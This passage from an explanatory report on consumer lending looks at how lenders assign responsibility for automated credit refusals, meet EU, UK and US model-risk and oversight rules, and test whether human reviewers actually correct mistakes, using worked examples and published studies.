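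Ending the freeze automatically after a missed deadline is the most contestable part of the timetable. A fraudster could wait for the deadline to pass, and a flood of requests could overwhelm the reviewers, as happened in 2020. But without this rule, the bank saves work by leaving a case undecided. The bank can limit the danger by letting the senior officer extend the freeze for a fixed period, with written reasons specific to the customer rather than a standard phrase such as "security concerns". The bank should also reconsider partial release at every extension.

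Compensation is a poor substitute for a quick review. When a NatWest customer could not access £60,000 for six months, CIFO said its usual remedy was simple interest of 8 percent a year, or £2,400, but it considered the full sum unfair to the bank because NatWest was not entirely to blame. At the same rate, Daniel would get less than €9 for two weeks without the €2,900. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5204695*, an investigator proposed £150, less than a month's rent, for the trouble of a blocked account, because the bank had given too little information to satisfy her that it had treated the customer fairly.

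## Assigning ownership of automated decisions inside a lender

The timetable for Daniel's frozen account works only if the bank has already named the duty manager who acts when a colleague misses a deadline, and the senior officer who takes over after that. Lenders also need to assign responsibility for automated refusals in advance. Different departments usually maintain the data, rules, model and cut-off that combine to produce each refusal. If nobody is responsible for the combination, a reviewer who finds a fault may correct one customer's file but find nobody with the power to correct the others.

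A lender can use a register to record who is responsible for its automated decisions. The register has one entry for each class of decision, such as refusals of unsecured loans up to €10,000. Each entry names the decision owner and the accountable senior manager, and lists every version of the rules, model and cut-off with its start date. The software stores the entry's number with every refusal, so an employee who has only the customer's letter can find out who was responsible on that date. To test the register, the lender could pick 20 recent refusals at random and telephone the owner named for each.

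### Eight roles

Five other roles support the reviewer, the decision owner and the accountable senior manager. The model owner builds or buys the model and keeps it working. The independent validator, who had no part in building the model, tests it. Compliance checks that the lender follows the law, and internal audit checks that everyone else does their job. The credit committee, a group of senior lending and risk managers, sets lending policy.

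| Role | May change | Must record | Escalates to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The outcome of one customer's case | Evidence, reasons and any suspected fault | Decision owner |
| Decision owner | The policy rules, the cut-off within the committee's limits, and whether software decides at all | Each change with its date and reason, and the past decisions it affects | Accountable senior manager |
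| Model owner | The model's data and code, though a new version needs the validator's approval | Tests, known weaknesses and monitoring results for each version | Decision owner |
| Independent validator | Whether a version may go live, and on what conditions | Findings, conditions and disagreements with the model owner | Credit committee |
| Compliance | Customer notices and the review procedure, and it may halt a practice it considers unlawful | Legal assessments, complaints and breaches | Accountable senior manager, then the board |
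| Internal audit | Nothing in the process it examines | Findings, and a deadline for correcting each | The board's audit committee |
| Credit committee | Lending policy and the limits for the cut-off | Its reasons, the figures it saw and any dissent | The board |
| Accountable senior manager | Staff, budget and authority, and may stop any automated process in the area | What they delegated, what they learned and what they did about it | Chief executive and the board |

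The model owner and the decision owner are easy to confuse. When the software estimated Ines's default probability at 9.4 percent, the model owner was responsible for the estimate and the decision owner for refusing everyone above 7.7 percent. The software that sorts bank transactions feeds the model but isn't part of it, so the lender should explicitly assign it an owner. The model owner is the natural choice, because a wrong income figure makes the estimate unreliable.

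A reviewer who escalates a fault should still finish the customer's case. Ines doesn't have to wait for the lender to fix its software, because the reviewer can count her income by hand.

More people should be able to stop a model than to restart it. In this arrangement, the model owner, the decision owner, the validator, compliance and the senior manager can each suspend a version, but only the decision owner can bring it back, and only with the validator's agreement. Someone will occasionally stop a sound model, which does little harm if the previous version is ready to take over. Without a previous version, a lender with 4,000 applications a week would need about 57 full-time underwriters to assess them by hand at half an hour each, so people would be reluctant to stop the model.

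A small lender can't fill eight posts, so one person can be both decision owner and senior manager, and an outside expert can validate the model once a year and after each change. But the model owner should not validate their own work.

### A model that mistakes fees for gifts

Suppose Ines's lender has corrected the way its software treats transfers like hers, and installs version 4 on 1 March 2027. Version 4 labels payments from private individuals as gifts and leaves them out of income. Leyla teaches the piano, and her pupils' parents pay her by bank transfer, so version 4 finds almost no income for her. The lender refuses her a loan that it would have approved with version 3.

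The validator had the first chance to notice the fault. Before launch, the lender could have run both versions on last year's applications and compared the incomes for each type of work. A validator who looked only at overall accuracy could easily have missed the fault, because freelancers make up 6 percent of this lender's applicants.

The model owner should notice the error after launch. The lender normally refuses 35 percent of its 4,000 weekly applicants. Version 4 raises the refusal rate among the 240 freelancers from 35 to 50 percent, which adds 36 wrong refusals a week. The overall refusal rate rises only to 35.9 percent, and chance alone typically moves that weekly rate by about 0.8 percentage points. Chance moves the freelancers' rate by about 3 points, so a 15-point jump stands out after one week, but only if the weekly report separates applicants by the occupation they gave on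 the form.

| Deadline | Person | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 8 March, noon | Model owner | Report the jump, and run the week's applications through both versions to rule out another cause |
| 8 March, end of day | Decision owner | Return to version 3, and tell the reviewers, compliance and the senior manager |
| Friday 12 March | Decision owner | Rerun every adverse decision since 1 March with version 3 |
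| Monday 22 March | Reviewers | Check the results that changed and write to the customers |
| Friday 16 April | Validator | Explain to the credit committee why the test missed the fault, and propose a better one |

These are the lender's own deadlines. If the decision owner has not acted by the end of 8 March, the model owner can suspend version 4 and report directly to the senior manager. Every role also needs a deputy so that the fault does not continue while someone is on holiday.

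By that evening, version 4 has wrongly refused about 41 people. The decision owner should still rerun all of the roughly 1,640 refusals since the launch, not only those of people who described themselves as freelancers, because Ines, who has a part-time job at a school, would probably have ticked "employed". The rerun should also include applicants who received a smaller loan than they asked for, because the missing income could have reduced the amount.

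Before the lender grants the loan on the changed result, a reviewer has to check that Leyla can still afford the instalments and ask whether she still wants the money, since she may have borrowed elsewhere in the meantime. The letter to her should admit the mistake, or she may take it for advertising. Compliance considers whether the fault affected some groups more, for example women or recent immigrants, and whether the lender has to report it to a supervisor. Internal audit does not help correct the fault, but can later check whether everyone met the deadlines.

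If the weekly report did not separate freelancers, version 4 would produce about one request for review a week, at the 3 percent take-up rate assumed for Ines's lender. A reviewer who reported the first case could end the fault within perhaps three weeks, after about 108 wrong refusals. If reviewers only corrected each file and nobody examined the model until the end of the quarter, the lender would wrongly refuse 468 people in 13 weeks, and 14 of them would request a review.

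### Oversight under the AI Act

From 2 December 2027, two articles of the EU's AI Act will give part of this arrangement a legal basis. Article 14 covers the design of high-risk systems, which include most AI that scores people for credit. The provider, meaning the firm that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, spot anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

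Article 14 only requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a person does not have to look at every refusal. It also lets the lender divide these abilities among several people. A lender that names its reviewers as the overseers and does nothing more will probably fall short. Reviewers can reverse an output, but they see only the few customers who ask for a review, and most reviewers would miss the jump in refusals that version 4 caused.

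Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the firm that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A lender that builds its own model is both provider and deployer and must comply with both articles.

A lender can meet some of these conditions and still fail another. A reviewer who understands the score but has to ask a manager before approving anyone lacks authority. A reviewer who has full authority but must handle 200 files a day lacks support. A decision owner who may stop the model but has never practised returning to the previous version lacks training. The lender can use records of working hours, training and interventions as evidence that it meets every condition.

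Article 26(5) of the AI Act also requires the deployer to monitor the system and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk. A bank that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial services law is treated as fulfilling the monitoring duty. Banking supervisors already enforce these rules, including those on model risk.

### Model risk guidance in Britain and the United States

Model risk is the risk of harm from a model that is wrong or used for the wrong purpose. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its principles for managing this risk in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. Under the statement, a bank should keep an inventory of its models and rank them by risk, make a senior manager accountable for the whole framework, and have people who did not develop a model validate it. It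 should apply the same standards to models it buys.

SS1/23 applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Many smaller banks and all non-bank lenders are outside it, though they could sensibly copy the roles. The statement covers more than AI. According to Financial Institutions News's summary of an April 2026 letter from the Bank's deputy governors Breeden and Woods to the Chancellor, the regulators deliberately included factors relevant to AI models and planned to build on the principles during 2026.

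On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which share the supervision of US banks, replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management known as SR 11-7. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that the earlier guidance is rescinded. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) also supersedes a 2021 statement on models for money-laundering controls, so a single text now covers credit models and many of the systems behind account freezes.

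The new guidance is weaker than the 2011 guidance it replaced. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, but the timing now depends on the model and its use.

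The definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, and some software that refuses people relies on these. The rule that gave Marta $800 of rent would probably fall outside the definition, so a lender that assigned owners only to "models" would have nobody in charge of that rule. Version 4 would probably also fall outside if it followed a fixed list of keywords, although a version that had learned from past transactions might count as a model. The agencies also excluded generative AI, the kind that writes text, because it is changing quickly, and left banks to choose suitable controls for it. KPMG reports that the agencies planned to request information from the public on AI models.

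The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", while the 2011 guidance referred to adverse consequences in general. If the lender lost the €135 it expected to earn on Ines's loan each time, 41 wrong refusals would cost it about €5,500. By that measure, a large bank could reasonably classify version 4 as immaterial and check it lightly. The measure leaves out the harm to Leyla, so the decision owner and compliance need their own, such as the number of people wrongly refused.

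The most useful part of the guidance for assigning roles is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who can bring about changes. These experts need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to be heard. A skilled junior validator does not provide effective challenge if the head of lending can ignore their objections. The agencies give more weight to the rigour of the validation than to the validator's place in the organisation, which helps small lenders. Validation normally comes before a model's first use. If a bank urgently needs a model earlier, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

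### What British supervisors found in October 2026

On 19 October 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice. It draws on the FCA's supervision, its contacts with the industry, and a programme in which firms test AI with the regulator. It contains 20 brief case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA does not state what sample of firms the case studies come from, so they show which mistakes occur but not how often.

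The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms introduced AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them. When problems emerged, these firms had no clear way to escalate issues or challenge decisions, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. At such a lender, the model owner would have the alarming figures on 8 March and nobody to report them to. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that other firms did not adapt their monitoring when their systems changed, which could let a fault like the one in version 4 persist for months. One firm did better by having an independent ethics panel review proposed uses before launch.

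Firms had been more confident three years earlier. *FS2/23* (2023), the Bank of England's summary of responses to a discussion paper, reports that respondents considered existing governance structures and the rules on senior managers sufficient to deal with AI risks. The rules may still be sufficient, since a firm can ignore good rules, but some firms' governance structures evidently were not.

The FCA's view of the roles resembles the table above. According to Mondaq (2026), the board should set the strategy and receive regular information about outcomes. Senior managers should own the risks in their areas from the design stage, and must understand the technical detail well enough to question it without having to master it. Compliance, risk and audit staff need the expertise to challenge a system and the authority to intervene. The FCA also warned firms against relying too heavily on a person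 to catch bad results, and would rather they corrected the system. If a reviewer regularly has to overturn refusals of similar applicants, that suggests the system needs correcting.

Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, objected that the findings give little indication of what the regulator expects. The objection is fair, because "sufficient understanding" doesn't tell a senior manager how much she needs to understand. She could at least ask for the refusal rate by type of applicant and the name of the person who can stop each model. More precise expectations may follow. The Mills Review examined AI in retail finance for the FCA, and A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), expects the senior managers regime to stay unchanged, with clarification of how it applies to autonomous AI.

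On 26 October, the Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in financial services. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86 percent used AI, compared with 75 percent in 2024. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed, and that most of the detailed findings rest on only the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Ten firms accounted for 43 percent of all the AI systems and 62 percent of the most important ones, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

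Among the 105 firms, 80 percent had deployed AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks by themselves. Most supported decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2 percent of respondents had given agents broad autonomy, and fewer than 10 percent expected to use them for high-impact decisions such as approving outcomes for customers. These figures exclude ordinary scorecards, which are not agents.

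### Scores and models from outside

Leyla's lender may not have written version 4 itself. In the 2026 survey, outside suppliers provided 39 percent of firms' AI systems and 53 percent of the most important ones, both well above the 2024 figures. The decision owner must still be an employee of the lender, since the supplier did not choose the cut-off and cannot grant the loan. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA's position is that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms or technology vendors. If the supplier is a credit bureau and the lender draws strongly on its score, the SCHUFA ruling makes the bureau answerable for the score, but the lender remains responsible too.

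A model bought from a supplier also needs an owner inside the lender. This person cannot rewrite the code, but can test each version, choose when to install it, and stop using the model. The US agencies acknowledge that a supplier may withhold code, data and methods, but still expect a bank to understand the model's design and compare its results with what borrowers did.

A lender can test a model without seeing its code. It could send the supplier's software 100 pairs of invented applicants. The two applicants in each pair would be identical, except that one earns a salary and the other earns the same amount in fees from private clients. If version 4 counted the salaries and ignored most of the fees, the fault would be obvious before any real customer applied. Repeating the test with every new version would cost the lender almost nothing.

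The lender can do this only if it knows a new version is coming. The FCA recommends that firms consider negotiating a right to advance notice of changes that might affect them. Thirty days' notice, a period in which both versions run side by side, and a right to return to the old one would have been enough for the lender to handle version 4.

The contract should also cover what reviewers need. For an individual case, the supplier should provide the main factors, the data used with their source and date, and the software version that produced the result. It should answer a reviewer's questions within a few working days, because the lender's own deadline keeps running, and be able to recalculate the result with corrected data. It should also keep old versions for as long as customers can challenge past decisions. In the survey, firms reported negotiating over audit rights, model updates, incidents,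 and transparency about training data and model behaviour. General information about how a model behaves does not explain why the software treated Leyla's fees as gifts, so the lender should ask for individual explanations separately.

A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. In the survey, three companies accounted for 54 percent of firms' relationships with online model suppliers, and only a minority of firms had tested a plan for leaving their provider. A lender that cannot get an explanation could let the software approve applications and have an underwriter decide any it would refuse. At 1,400 refusals a week and half an hour each, that would take about 20 full-time underwriters, so it suits a lender with a few dozen refusals a week better than one the size of Leyla's. A large lender that doesn't want to hire them has a strong reason to insist on explanations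 or buy from another supplier.

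## Checking whether reviews correct mistakes

Leyla's lender can detect a faulty model by watching refusal rates, but it can learn little about its reviewers that way. A reviewer who upholds every refusal still leaves complete files, each with a name, a date, a reason and a letter to the customer. The lender therefore has to check its records for signs that reviews are failing, and test its reviewers on cases where it knows the right answer. A refusal is wrong if a careful reviewer with all the evidence would change it, whether or not the customer would have repaid.

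### Signs of failure in the records

Each common failure leaves a trace, although the same trace can have an innocent cause.

| Failure | Sign in the records | Innocent cause to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer follows the score | First views almost always match the software's recommendation, and letters repeat its reason codes | The software is usually right about the people who ask |
| The reviewer lacks authority | Notes favour the customer but someone else refuses, or approvals stop just below the reviewer's limit | Larger loans are riskier |
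| The reviewer has too little time | Review times cluster around the target, and overturns fall in busy weeks | Busy weeks bring more weak requests |
| The reviewer has no new evidence | Files contain only what the software had, with no calls or new documents | Customers had nothing to add |
| The lender penalises overrides | Overturns fall after an appraisal or after an approved loan defaults | The lender has corrected a fault in the model |

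A lender can check most of these signs with a simple count. If reviewers can approve exceptions of up to €10,000 without a manager, the lender can sort the exceptions by size. A cluster between €9,000 and €10,000 with almost nothing above suggests that reviewers are reducing loans to avoid asking a manager. The lender can also count the files that gained a document, a call note or a corrected figure during the review. If nine in ten gained nothing, reviewers are mostly repeating the first decision, perhaps because the refusal notice never invited new evidence.

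Penalties for reviewers are harder to find because no manager has to announce them. If Tomasz's reviewer approves his loan and he defaults, the loss can be traced to the reviewer, but if the reviewer wrongly refuses him, nobody will know. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an experiment that could remove this imbalance because it used old loans with known outcomes. The 175 participants, who played loan officers, lost ten cents for firmly approving a borrower who had defaulted and the same for firmly refusing one who had repaid.

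Extra paperwork can discourage reviewers from correcting mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A lender creates the same conditions if it lets a reviewer uphold a refusal with one click but demands a page of reasons to overturn it. The lender may still want a second opinion on large exceptions, but it should require equally full reasons for upholding and overturning a refusal.

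### Professionals who could overrule an AI

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals who could overrule an AI made better or fairer decisions. The participants were 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

The applicants were 528 members of the public. In the lending part, each received 100 points, which an imaginary project turned into 300. They then decided how many points to send back to the lender. The researchers trained AI models to predict who would send back the most. A "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

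Each banking professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to. About a third worked alone, a third saw the generic model's grades and a third saw the fair model's. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had repaid more. Human resources professionals made similar choices about whom to hire for an arithmetic task.

The bankers who worked alone chose applicants who repaid 109 points on average, which was not significantly better than choosing at random. With the generic AI, bankers averaged 110 points, but they would have averaged 120 if they had always followed its advice. With the fair AI, they averaged 107 and would have averaged 115 if they had done the same. Even when the AI strongly preferred one applicant, the bankers chose that person only about 55 percent of the time, slightly above the 50 percent expected by chance.

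The professionals did not reject the advice selectively either. The generic AI favoured men and Germans, and its grades shifted choices against women and Italians. Participants followed it as often as others followed the fair AI, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Without any AI, the professionals had tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that tendency, but German participants remained biased against Italians.

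*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper on the experiment, concludes that the results show algorithm aversion (a reluctance to take a machine's advice), not automation bias. A lender that worries only about reviewers who copy the score could therefore overlook reviewers who depart from it for bad reasons.

The experiment is a better test of reviews in cases like Tomasz's than in cases like Ines's, because the professionals had the same facts as the AI and could not telephone an applicant or open a bank statement. Repaying points in a game also differs from repaying a car loan after losing a job. The results may overstate the advantage of following the AI, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate group of applicants. Still, they are a reason for caution about exceptions when a reviewer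 has little beyond the model's data and his own impression.

A lender cannot learn how its reviewers use a score by asking them. How much participants said they had relied on the AI was not significantly related to how often they followed it. The 13 participants interviewed afterwards generally put their employer's perspective first and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which a lender has only if it tests its reviewers.

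### How often people accept wrong advice

Experiments on automation bias need to distinguish good reliance from bad. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the general public. It classifies responses by whether people followed the advice and whether the advice was correct. People followed incorrect advice in 9.0 percent of cases in one sample and 3.9 percent in the other.

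Those rates include people who accepted a wrong recommendation, but the study's design could not detect another kind of automation bias, failing to act because the system gave no warning. This second error may matter more in credit reviews. In Ines's case, for example, the software gave no sign that any income was missing.

A stricter measure counts the cases in which someone first judges correctly, then changes their mind after seeing wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, takes this measure from an earlier review of the field. Loan experiments can use it too. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants judged each application from 11 facts, such as income and loan amount, before they saw any advice. A lender already has the data if its reviewers write down a first view before opening the score. It can search for reviews in which the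 first view favoured the customer, the final decision did not, and no new evidence arrived in between.

Evidence that experts accept wrong advice is weaker than the general literature suggests. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who are paid small sums per task and had no stake in the subject. Studies in which experts did something like their real job found much weaker evidence of bias, and these included all four that found none. This suggests that people check better when they know the work and have a reason to care about the result. A lender can provide both through its choice of reviewers and the time it gives them.

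People who intervene can still make decisions worse. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) analyses a lender that refers a model's uncertain predictions to an employee. Discrimination is most troubling when the employee refuses an applicant the model would have approved. An employee can also approve someone the model would have refused, from a group it has little information about. A referral before the decision allows both outcomes, whereas a review after a refusal allows only the second, since the customer has already lost the loan.

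### Green's criticism of human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, has made the best-known case against relying on people to oversee algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies require. He also concluded that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because officials and vendors can point to the human in the process without fixing the algorithm, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

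Green was writing about governments, but a lender can make the same mistake. It could defend the rule that assigned Marta $800 of rent by saying that anyone may ask for a review. Only 14 of the 468 people whom version 4 would wrongly refuse in a quarter would ask for one, so even perfect reviewers would leave 454 without a loan if nobody passed on what the reviewers found. Green's conclusion about legitimacy holds here even if his conclusion about people's abilities is too pessimistic.

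He also says that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). This is partly a problem of money, and an employer could solve it by hiring more reviewers.

One reply to Green is that much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with no stake in the task. Another is that some cases need human judgement. HIIG considers it indispensable in ambiguous cases in its case study of credit lending, and asks how people and software can work together to make assessments fairer and easier to understand. Neither reply is a reason to rely on reviewers who have not been tested.

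The most convincing reply is that a customer who asks for a review can supply a fact the algorithm never had, whereas Green's overseers mainly watch an algorithm's output. Ines's reviewer only had to read a bank statement, not predict default better than the model. Even if review cannot make a lending system safe, abolishing it would leave her with no remedy for the mistake in her case.

Under Green's alternative, institutional oversight, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting the algorithm. The evidence requirement is the most practical part to apply to lenders. A lender should not cite its review procedure as a reason to trust the model until it has measured how many mistakes its reviewers catch.

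Few firms appear to measure whether reviews correct mistakes. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84 percent of firms using AI said they checked its outputs. Two thirds said they checked significantly, and 2 percent reported no oversight. The regulator concludes that practice varies widely. The figures are self-reported and cover all uses of AI, not only decisions about people. They also don't measure whether the checks find mistakes.

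The ICO also explains why firms may not check whether reviews correct mistakes. When an automated decision goes wrong, the customer bears much of the harm through delay, stress or an unfair result. If a lender wrongly refuses Ines credit, its accounts don't show the profit it lost, while she may have to do without a car.

### What happened when refused businesses appealed

The longest records of reviewed lending decisions come from small business loans. From 2011, UK firms with a turnover of up to £25 million could appeal when a bank refused them credit. The banks' trade association appointed Russel Griggs as independent external reviewer. According to Barclays' *The Appeals Process FAQs*, his job was to check that each bank followed the process correctly.

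*Leave to appeal* (Griggs, 2013) reports that 2,177 firms appealed in the first year and that the banks overturned 39.5 percent of the refusals. A refusal counted as overturned if the bank and the customer reached an agreement that satisfied both. This would include a firm that asked for £50,000 and accepted £30,000, so the figure is not the share of refusals that were simply wrong.

The share of appeals that succeeded then fell. The Independent's *Small talk* reported 3,518 appeals in the year to March 2014, of which almost 32 percent succeeded. City A.M.'s *Banks treat small firms better as fewer loan rejections overturned* reported a rate of 20.8 percent later in 2014, with 2,810 appeals in nine months.

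Politicians disagreed about what the first figure meant. A Treasury minister had written that a rate of 40 percent showed the process worked. In a Commons debate on 17 June 2014, an MP replied that in another system such a rate would suggest that something was wrong with the first decisions (Parallel Parliament, 2014). Both could have been right, since good reviewers overturn many refusals when the original decisions are poor.

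Griggs credited the later fall to more thorough assessments by the banks. The sixth annual report on the process, quoted by MPA, attributed it more specifically to a "refer" step that banks had added, in which staff looked at a proposal again before declining it. Much of the correction therefore happened earlier and no longer counted as an overturn. If a lender did the same for consumers, its overturn rate would fall even though its staff were correcting more mistakes.

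The rate also covers only the firms that appealed. City A.M.'s *Banks deemed open to lending* reported that banks rejected 14 percent of applications and that 2 percent of the rejected firms appealed. It calculated that only 0.2 percent of applicants were refused initially and again on appeal, and the official taskforce concluded that banks were "open for business". But the calculation leaves out the 98 percent of rejected firms that never appealed, and nobody knows how many would have succeeded.

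Ireland's Credit Review, which the finance minister set up in 2010, examines refusals itself. It takes cases of up to €3 million from small businesses and farms, and recommends what credit the bank could offer. The bank may decline the recommendation but has to explain why. By the end of 2024 Credit Review had received 1,425 applications, concluded 1,014 and upheld 597 appeals, according to the Irish government's *Minister Donohoe welcomes Credit Review’s Market Commentary Report*. In some of the upheld cases, the bank only had to reassess the loan later if the business met agreed targets.

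Credit Review's success rate depends on which cases are counted. The 597 upheld appeals are 42 percent of all applications and 59 percent of concluded cases. Credit Review has advertised a rate of over 80 percent for the business owners it supported. That figure mostly reflects how banks respond to its recommendations, and it is consistent with the Irish Farmers Journal's *The Credit Review Office*, which reports that banks accept about four in five. In 2014, 56 percent of all appeals succeeded, according to The Journal's *Been knocked back for a business loan?*, so the Irish rate has not fallen as the British one did.

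These results do not give consumer lenders a target. The upheld Irish appeals led to €82.8 million of credit, or nearly €140,000 each on average. That amount justifies far more work than a loan of €8,000. The businesses could present accounts and plans, and only a small, self-selected group appealed. Bank staff rather than a model made many of the refusals, although TaxAssist's *Banks judging SMEs "harshly" during lending appeals* reports that some British refusals rested on the owner's personal credit score. Elena, the self-employed carpenter, is closer to these cases than Jonas is.

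The lesson about evidence applies to automated decisions better than the rates do. The Irish Farmers Journal describes a farmer with healthy accounts whose direct debits had bounced because regular transfers from another account arrived too late. The farmer scheduled the transfers earlier and got an overdraft. A scoring model would probably have recorded only the bounced payments. Another farmer was refused credit, but the decision was overturned after he supplied more information about a half-built shed.

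Credit Review also reports that automated processing has left small firms without the adviser who used to help them with an application, and that refusals are often too generic to be of much use. A new Act makes Credit Review an independent statutory body and allows the government to extend its work to regulated non-bank lenders, according to the Irish government's *Tánaiste Simon Harris and Minister Robert Troy welcome the enactment*.

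### Why the overturn rate misleads

If a lender completes 2,100 reviews in a year and overturns 63 refusals, its overturn rate is 3 percent. At least three different kinds of reviewer could produce that rate.

| Reviewer | Wrong refusals among the 2,100 | Wrong refusals overturned | Sound refusals overturned | Overturn rate | Wrong refusals left in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 30 percent of mistakes | 210 | 63 | 0 | 3% | 147 |
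| Catches every mistake | 63 | 63 | 0 | 3% | 0 |
| Picks files at random | 210 | About 6 | About 57 | 3% | About 204 |

If reviewers never overturn a sound refusal, the overturn rate is the share of refusals that are wrong multiplied by the share of those mistakes that reviewers catch. The rate is 3 percent for a reviewer who catches 30 percent of mistakes when 10 percent of refusals are wrong, and also for one who catches every mistake when 3 percent are wrong. The lender knows only the overturn rate, so it cannot work out either share.

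A target for the overturn rate makes this worse. Reviewers can reach a 10 percent minimum by approving weak cases, or stay below a 2 percent limit by no longer looking for mistakes. The rate is still worth recording, because a sudden change is a reason to investigate. But a lender needs at least one independent measure of how many mistakes its reviewers catch.

### Planted cases

A planted case is a test file for which the lender already knows the right answer. The easiest way to make one is to take a past case that a reviewer corrected, put the mistake back and change the customer's details. Ines's file would again show an income of €1,900, with the transfers still visible in her bank statements. A colleague can play the customer if the reviewer calls. Reviewers should know that the lender uses planted cases, but not which files they are.

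Some files should contain no mistake, so that a reviewer cannot do well by overturning every decision. Experiments on loan approval use a similar mix of cases. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), each participant practised on eight loan requests and then decided eight more, with some of the AI's predictions right and others wrong.

Suppose a lender's reviewer has overturned 63 refusals, and the lender plants 40 files with a mistake and 20 without. A reviewer who catches 30 percent of mistakes will find about 12 of the 40, and a perfect reviewer will find all 40. The lender can then estimate how many of its real refusals were wrong by dividing the 63 overturns by the catch rate, which gives 63 ÷ 0.3 = 210 for the first reviewer and 63 ÷ 1 = 63 for the second. At 45 minutes each, the 60 planted files take 45 hours, or about 3 percent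 of the year's 1,575 hours of reviewing.

The estimate is rough because a reviewer who finds 12 of 40 planted mistakes could have a true catch rate of about 18 to 45 percent, which would put the number of wrong refusals between about 140 and 350. The test can distinguish a poor reviewer from an excellent one, but it can't reliably detect small differences between reviewers. The estimate also assumes that planted mistakes are as hard to find as real ones. If every planted file contains a missing transfer, reviewers will soon learn to look for transfers, so the lender should vary the mistakes and include some that the software does not hint at.

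Planted cases suit wrong data and misapplied rules. They do not suit Tomasz's case, because careful reviewers could reasonably disagree about it.

### A blind second review

For judgements like Tomasz's, the lender can have a second person review the same file without seeing the first reviewer's decision. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) shows how to do this on a larger scale. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a claim. Each participant checked whether 12 randomly assigned cases met the legal requirements, either with or without an AI assistant. The researchers gave some cases to several people, so each group made 204 evaluations of 168 cases. They also recorded how long participants spent on each requirement and how confident they were.

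Participants had ten minutes per case, and the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a similar setting in a lender's system would uphold refusals that nobody had finished reviewing. An auditor should check what the software records when a reviewer runs out of time.

The reviewer who catches 30 percent of mistakes upholds 2,037 refusals, of which 147 are wrong. If a second reviewer re-examines a random sample of 200 of these refusals, about 14 will be wrong, and a second reviewer who catches 80 percent of mistakes would find 11 or 12 of them. If the first reviewer had caught every mistake, there would be none to find. The lender should include some overturned cases in the sample too, so that the second reviewer doesn't know that every file ended in a refusal.

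The work would take about 150 hours, and its results depend on how accurate the second reviewer is. A second reviewer who also catches 30 percent of mistakes would find about four, and the lender might conclude that the first review was nearly perfect. The lender should therefore choose second reviewers who did well on planted cases and give them more time. A third person should settle disagreements, because the second reviewer may be wrong. Frequent disagreement about exceptions may mean that the lender's written grounds are too vague.

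### Time per case

Software can log when a reviewer opens each document and when she decides. At Ines's lender, corrections should take about 25 minutes and judgements about 75. If judgements also take 25, reviewers are probably skipping something. The log may show, for example, that half of them never opened the customer's new documents.

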